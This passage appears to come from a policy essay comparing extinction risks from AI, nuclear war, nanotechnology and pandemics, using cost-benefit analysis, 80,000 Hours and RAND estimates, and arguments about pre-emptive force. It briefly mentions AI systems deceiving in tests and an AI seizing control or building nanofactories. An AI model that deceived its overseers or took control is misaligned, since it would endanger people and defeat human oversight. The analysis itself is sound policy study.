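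The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the usual precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. Precautions have risks too, so taken literally the principle forbids both acting and doing nothing. Freitas objected to banning all molecular manufacturing on similar grounds.

Sunstein favours a narrower principle. If an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, governments should pay special attention to the worst case, while still weighing the costs of precautions and the new risks they create. This is more sensible than maximin, and it justifies taking AGI seriously without a precise estimate. It helps less in choosing between dangers, because it also supports precautions against nuclear war, since a war that starved five billion people would be a catastrophe by any definition.

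In robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND and elsewhere developed for problems with deep uncertainty, analysts multiply probability by magnitude for each option under a wide range of assumptions. They look for an option that does acceptably under nearly all of them, even if it isn't the best under any.

AI and nuclear war can be compared under 12 combinations of assumptions, using three sets of estimates (the 2008 survey, the specialists and the superforecasters), two tolls for nuclear war and two weights for extinction. AI has the larger expected loss in nine, though the difference is negligible in one of them. Nuclear war has the larger loss in the other three, all of which use the higher toll and count only people alive now. Only the 2008 survey includes an estimate for a nanotechnology accident, which has the smallest expected loss in all four of that survey's combinations.

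## From a ranking of risks to policy priorities

A government that accepted the ranking should still set its priorities by how much risk the next dollar or hour of attention would remove. Premise 6 instead assumes that it should concentrate on the largest risk. A programme that cuts a five per cent risk by a thousandth of its size removes 0.005 percentage points, while one that costs the same and cuts a one per cent risk by a hundredth removes 0.01 points. If both are risks of human extinction, the second programme is the better buy, even though it addresses the smaller risk.

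Returns also tend to fall as spending rises, because people usually fund the most useful work first. Suppose the first, second and third billion dollars spent on AI safety would remove 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 points of extinction risk, and the first billion spent on preventing nuclear war would remove 0.015. Spending all $3 billion on AI safety would remove 0.035 points. Moving the last billion to preventing nuclear war would raise the total to 0.045, so even someone certain that AI is the greater danger should fund both.

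### Where an extra person would help most

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Its co-founder Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, explains that an extra person can have the greatest effect on problems like these. Other writers call the three qualities importance, tractability and neglectedness, and define them so that multiplying them gives the good an extra dollar would do:

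The good done per extra dollar spent on a problem is the product of three factors: the good done per share of the problem solved, the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

The middle terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because it separates how bad a problem is from how much it would shrink with more work and how much work people are already doing on it.

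In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Elsewhere it estimates that fewer than 10,000 work on all the risks from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year, but they rely on a 2020 estimate that is probably much too low now.

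The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, put investment in dealing with climate change at about $1.9 trillion in 2023, though much of that bought power stations and cars that people needed anyway. Spending to prevent nuclear war is harder to count. The nine nuclear states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, but the main argument about deterrence is whether that money prevents war or makes it worse. Private foundations give only tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce the danger.

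Governments have made some progress on both of the older risks. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has a little over 12,000 now, and solar power has become cheap partly because governments subsidised it. The record on AI is mixed. Training can reduce deception in tests, and better security might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody knows whether today's methods will work on far more capable systems.

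Nanotechnology is the most neglected of these risks. According to 80,000 Hours, about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. On a naive calculation, this makes it look like the best cause. One more person would double its workforce but increase the number working on AI alignment and control by only 0.1 per cent. Suppose the risk of extinction from replicators is 0.05 per cent, a hundredth of the risk from AI, and that doubling the workforce on either problem would cut its risk by the same fraction. The extra person would then reduce risk ten times as much by working on nanotechnology.

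The assumption about equal fractions is the weak point, because AI researchers can experiment on existing systems, whereas a specialist on replicators has no machine to test or factory to inspect. 80,000 Hours lists atomically precise manufacturing as only "sometimes recommended". Its reasons are that the technology may be impossible, work this early might change nothing, warning signs will probably appear first, and publicity could speed up something harmful. It also thinks nuclear weapons and AI are more likely to threaten humanity's existence. It cites a guess by the researcher Ben Snodin, which he calls unstable, that advanced nanotechnology has a four or five per cent chance of arriving by 2040.

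Open Philanthropy reached a similar view in 2015. It found mainly a handful of small non-profits. The largest with a known income was the Foresight Institute, which had $814,135 in 2013. Open Philanthropy thought policy research might have little effect until scientists agreed on whether the technology was feasible. Its interviewees also thought that someone watching the field closely was very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government was working on it in secret.

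That is an argument for having a few people watch the field, and 80,000 Hours wants at least two or three to work on it full-time. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) finds it remarkable that researchers have almost completely ignored the subject since the early 2000s. This neglect is a good reason to hire a second and third person, but it would soon stop being a reason to hire more.

In the past two years 80,000 Hours has put more emphasis on AI. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added people using AI to seize power near the top. The list is advice for individuals choosing careers, who can assume that most other people will carry on as before. A government can't assume that about its own budget, so it needs a way to decide how much to spend in total.

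### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Economists already have a method for deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk, and it doesn't require concern for distant generations. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use such figures, which they call the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost.

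In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to human extinction, including the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. He used a lower value of life for very small risks, and conjectured that people might want no compensation for bearing minuscule ones. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on whether a court could stop such an experiment, objects that cost-benefit analysis is useful because it protects decisions from people's irrational reactions to risk, so analysts shouldn't put those reactions back in. At a standard $5 million a life, the article finds, the expected costs of accelerators appear to far exceed their benefits. Eight billion lives would be worth $40,000 trillion, so even a one in 100 million chance of losing them has an expected cost of $400 million. The objection is sound, but it means that ordinary cost-benefit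 analysis also has trouble with probabilities nobody can estimate.

Shulman and Thornley avoid that trouble by sticking to larger risks. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. From Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a 17 per cent chance of one this century, or about 1.85 per cent each decade. They then ask what it would be worth to the United States to cut the risk for one decade by 0.1 percentage points:

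1. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. The cut therefore lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at seven per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

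They expect that achieving the cut would cost less than $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. On these figures, a cut of one percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion, which gives the break-even points in the table.

| Measures over ten years | Estimated cost | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics | About $300 billion | 0.046 points, or 1 in 2,200 |
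| Reducing nuclear risk | Up to $10 billion | 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000 |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion | 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000 |
| Whole programme, with a margin | $400 billion | 0.062 points, or 1 in 1,600 |

Nearly all the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring waste water for new germs. The work on AI and nuclear war costs so little that it would be worth paying for even if it prevented a catastrophe in only one out of 65,000 decades like this one. A government could therefore fund both without first settling which is the bigger danger.

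The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This illustrates the claim but gives no reason to believe it. If the risk is a tenth of what they think, the same proportional cut would be worth about $65 billion, and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points is even harder to defend, since it implies that the programme would remove more than a quarter of all the risk in the decade. However, they also understate the benefits by leaving out foreigners' lives and every disaster that kills fewer than five billion people.

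Cost-benefit analysis also moves nuclear war up the ranking, because it counts mainly people now alive. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about five per cent, 50 times his figure for a nuclear war that permanently ends humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley accept that someone who cared mainly about the distant future would move some of the money for reducing nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

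Other studies show that a model's results depend heavily on what it compares. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much a benevolent planner would give up to avoid an AI catastrophe. Even if the chance of doom is around one per cent, the planner would sacrifice at least ten per cent of consumption every year, and the study concludes that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. But the model assumes that this sacrifice would eliminate the risk, which nobody knows how to do. The result shows that complete safety would be very valuable, but it doesn't show that spending another billion dollars would reduce the risk by much.

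*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues against general caution. It weighs the gains in income and health from science against the biological catastrophes it might make possible. The two would balance if such catastrophes added 0.16 percentage points to yearly death rates, equivalent to losing half of humanity every 320 years. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' estimates implied about a quarter of that increase, which would cancel 28 per cent of the benefits, and the superforecasters' estimates implied far less. A government that trusted either group might restrict particular experiments but would have no reason to slow science as a whole.

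### How governments compare the risks

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on these risks every ten years. According to the U.S. Code, each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, and of the risk from individual threats where feasible and credible. The law defines existential risk as human extinction only, which excludes the permanent loss of control that many AI researchers fear. It names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and "emerging technologies". It doesn't name nanotechnology, although the reports must also list threats comprehensively, including very unlikely ones.

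RAND carried out the first assessment, published as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). Willis, Narayanan and colleagues compared six hazards, which did not include nanotechnology because they took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology. They compared how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence was, rather than multiplying probability by magnitude. They found that estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They judged an AGI with the wrong goals to be a global danger with poor evidence, and found much better evidence on large asteroids, which hit the Earth about once in ten million years.

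Willis and colleagues recommend making detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and doing more research where it isn't. That suits emergency planners, who can't rehearse for a disaster nobody can describe. For AI, the team lists possible ways to prevent a catastrophe, including pausing development until safety protocols exist, but marks response and recovery as "not applicable". But governments that followed this recommendation strictly might have detailed plans for asteroids while still studying AI when it was too late to act.

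National risk registers are even less suited to assessing extinction risks. Britain's 2023 register assessed risks over only a few years, and its most severe category began at just over 1,000 deaths, so it would put a bad heatwave and a nuclear winter in the same category. It included AI as a long-term concern but had no entry for self-replicating machines.

The main AI laws in force in late 2026 don't depend on claims about extinction either. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice covers loss of control, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts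 as catastrophic if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The preamble to the European law mentions models that might be "self-replicating", but the term refers to software that copies itself.

Private organisations have also mostly stopped listing nanotechnology. The Global Challenges Foundation included it among the twelve risks in its 2015 report. Snodin (2021) wrote in *Nanotechnology*, an overview for the same foundation, that present-day products posed no global catastrophic risk, but that mature nanotechnology could enable very destructive weapons. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI and asteroids. RAND is an exception. Its campaign page *We must govern emerging technologies and guard against existential risks* groups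 nanotechnology with AI and biotechnology, but it sets out RAND's ambitions and does not assess the risk.

### Stopping a technology by force

If extinction outweighs every other harm, preventing it may seem to justify almost anything. In his 2002 article, Bostrom defended pre-emptive attack as a last resort, partly because he thought a country developing a sufficiently dangerous technology without proper regulation would already be committing aggression by endangering everyone else. He said the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to ordinary people in the country they attacked. He also wanted the public to accept the principle beforehand, since waiting for proof of the danger might mean waiting until everyone was dead.

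In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on training the largest AI systems. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the ban, and to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He thus treats the ranking of risks as overriding any competing consideration.

On a rough calculation, whether a government should risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI project depends on which forecasters it asks. Suppose bombing the project carries a ten per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion people, an expected loss of 500 million lives. Suppose also that bombing only halves the risk from the project, because someone else may build the same system later. If the project has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, roughly the figure the worried forecasters still held after eight weeks of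 discussion, bombing it saves 800 million lives in expectation. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, roughly the figure the sceptics still held, it saves four million. But if extinction counts as the loss of 100 times the present population, even the sceptics' figure comes close to justifying the attack.

Bostrom's condition that doing nothing would very probably lead to catastrophe would rule out nearly every real case. But governments judge for themselves whether they have met it. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and a dangerous AI project would be harder to recognise than a chemical weapons plant.

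Bostrom's other proposal, differential technological development, is much safer. Governments would try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines came before engineered diseases and ways of controlling AI came before the most powerful systems. They wouldn't need to be certain how large each risk is, but they would need to know which technologies protect people, and that isn't always clear. Joy, for example, feared that a planet-wide defence against replicators, which Hughes (2007) calls "blue goo" in *Global Technology Regulation*, would itself be dangerous.

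Bans have their own risks. The Kurzweil Library's *Killed by Goo!* (2004) reprints a mock list of three ways grey goo might kill people. The least likely is that tiny robots take someone apart. A more likely one is that a ban leaves molecular manufacturing to less scrupulous countries. The most likely is that officials find grey goo so ridiculous that they never make a policy for the weapons the technology could produce. The list came from supporters of molecular manufacturing, who had reason to dislike a ban, but the third possibility fairly describes what has happened since.

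### Whose values decide

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, lead author of *Climate Endgame*, argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built its own values into the study of extinction, in particular the belief that humanity should use technology to create as many happy lives as possible. Most people don't share this belief, yet it affects which dangers the field studies and what it is willing to sacrifice to prevent them. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of researchers and more say for the public.

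There is some evidence for the first part of this, since many of the people behind the published estimates came from one Oxford institute and the effective altruism movement. This doesn't make their estimates wrong, and a public vote couldn't settle how much soot from a nuclear war would reach the stratosphere. But these researchers have no special authority on how much future lives should count or how much freedom to give up for safety.

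Shulman and Thornley largely agree. They think a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would in principle have to cut pensions, medical care and the arts for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would vote it out. They therefore argue that people worried about the far future should ask governments for no more than cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for their descendants' sake. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough for large refuges where a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild.

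Shulman and Thornley may exaggerate how demanding the alternative is. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that the world spend at least a hundred times as much on existential risk as it did in 2020, which would still have been less than 0.1 per cent of its income. Someone can also care about future people as much as present ones and believe that governments may not force extreme sacrifices on people alive now. Shulman and Thornley's rule does have the advantage that officials can use it to decide where to stop.

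Public opinion on extinction also seems to give neither side clear support. In one survey, 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The figure rose to 50 per cent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

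A related worry is that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. Willis and colleagues quote several versions of it. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face recognition, argues that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones because they are real, and that warnings about extinction divert money and lawmakers' attention. Others make the same point about climate change, which is already ruining some of the world's poorest places.

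Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025. In three experiments with a total of more than 10,000 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. These participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, false information or lost jobs, and people in every group were more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that the public can hold both concerns at once, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time to pass laws, and it doesn't show how foundations divide their money.

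### Measures that serve several risks

Priorities conflict less when one measure reduces several dangers. If companies that make DNA to order check what they are making, they can obstruct a terrorist trying to engineer a virus, some routes to mirror bacteria, and an AI system that needs proteins for its first nanofactory. Keeping AI out of the systems that launch nuclear weapons would lower the risk of nuclear war whether or not AGI ever arrives. Food stores and ways to grow food with little sunlight would help after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, but would be little use against an AI system that had taken control.

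One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered disease ends civilisation only if it first infects more than a thousand people and then spreads out of control. If each step has a ten per cent chance, the total risk is one per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25. Adding up the separate benefits of the measures in a portfolio therefore overstates what they would achieve together.

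The lawyer Grant Wilson proposes using international law to reduce the risks from bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together. This combined approach may be the only one worth much effort for replicators at present, because inspectors and scientists who already met to discuss AI or dangerous biology could also monitor nanotechnology with little extra work. But each added technology brings in more industries and governments with something to lose, and an agreement on AI alone would already be hard to get.
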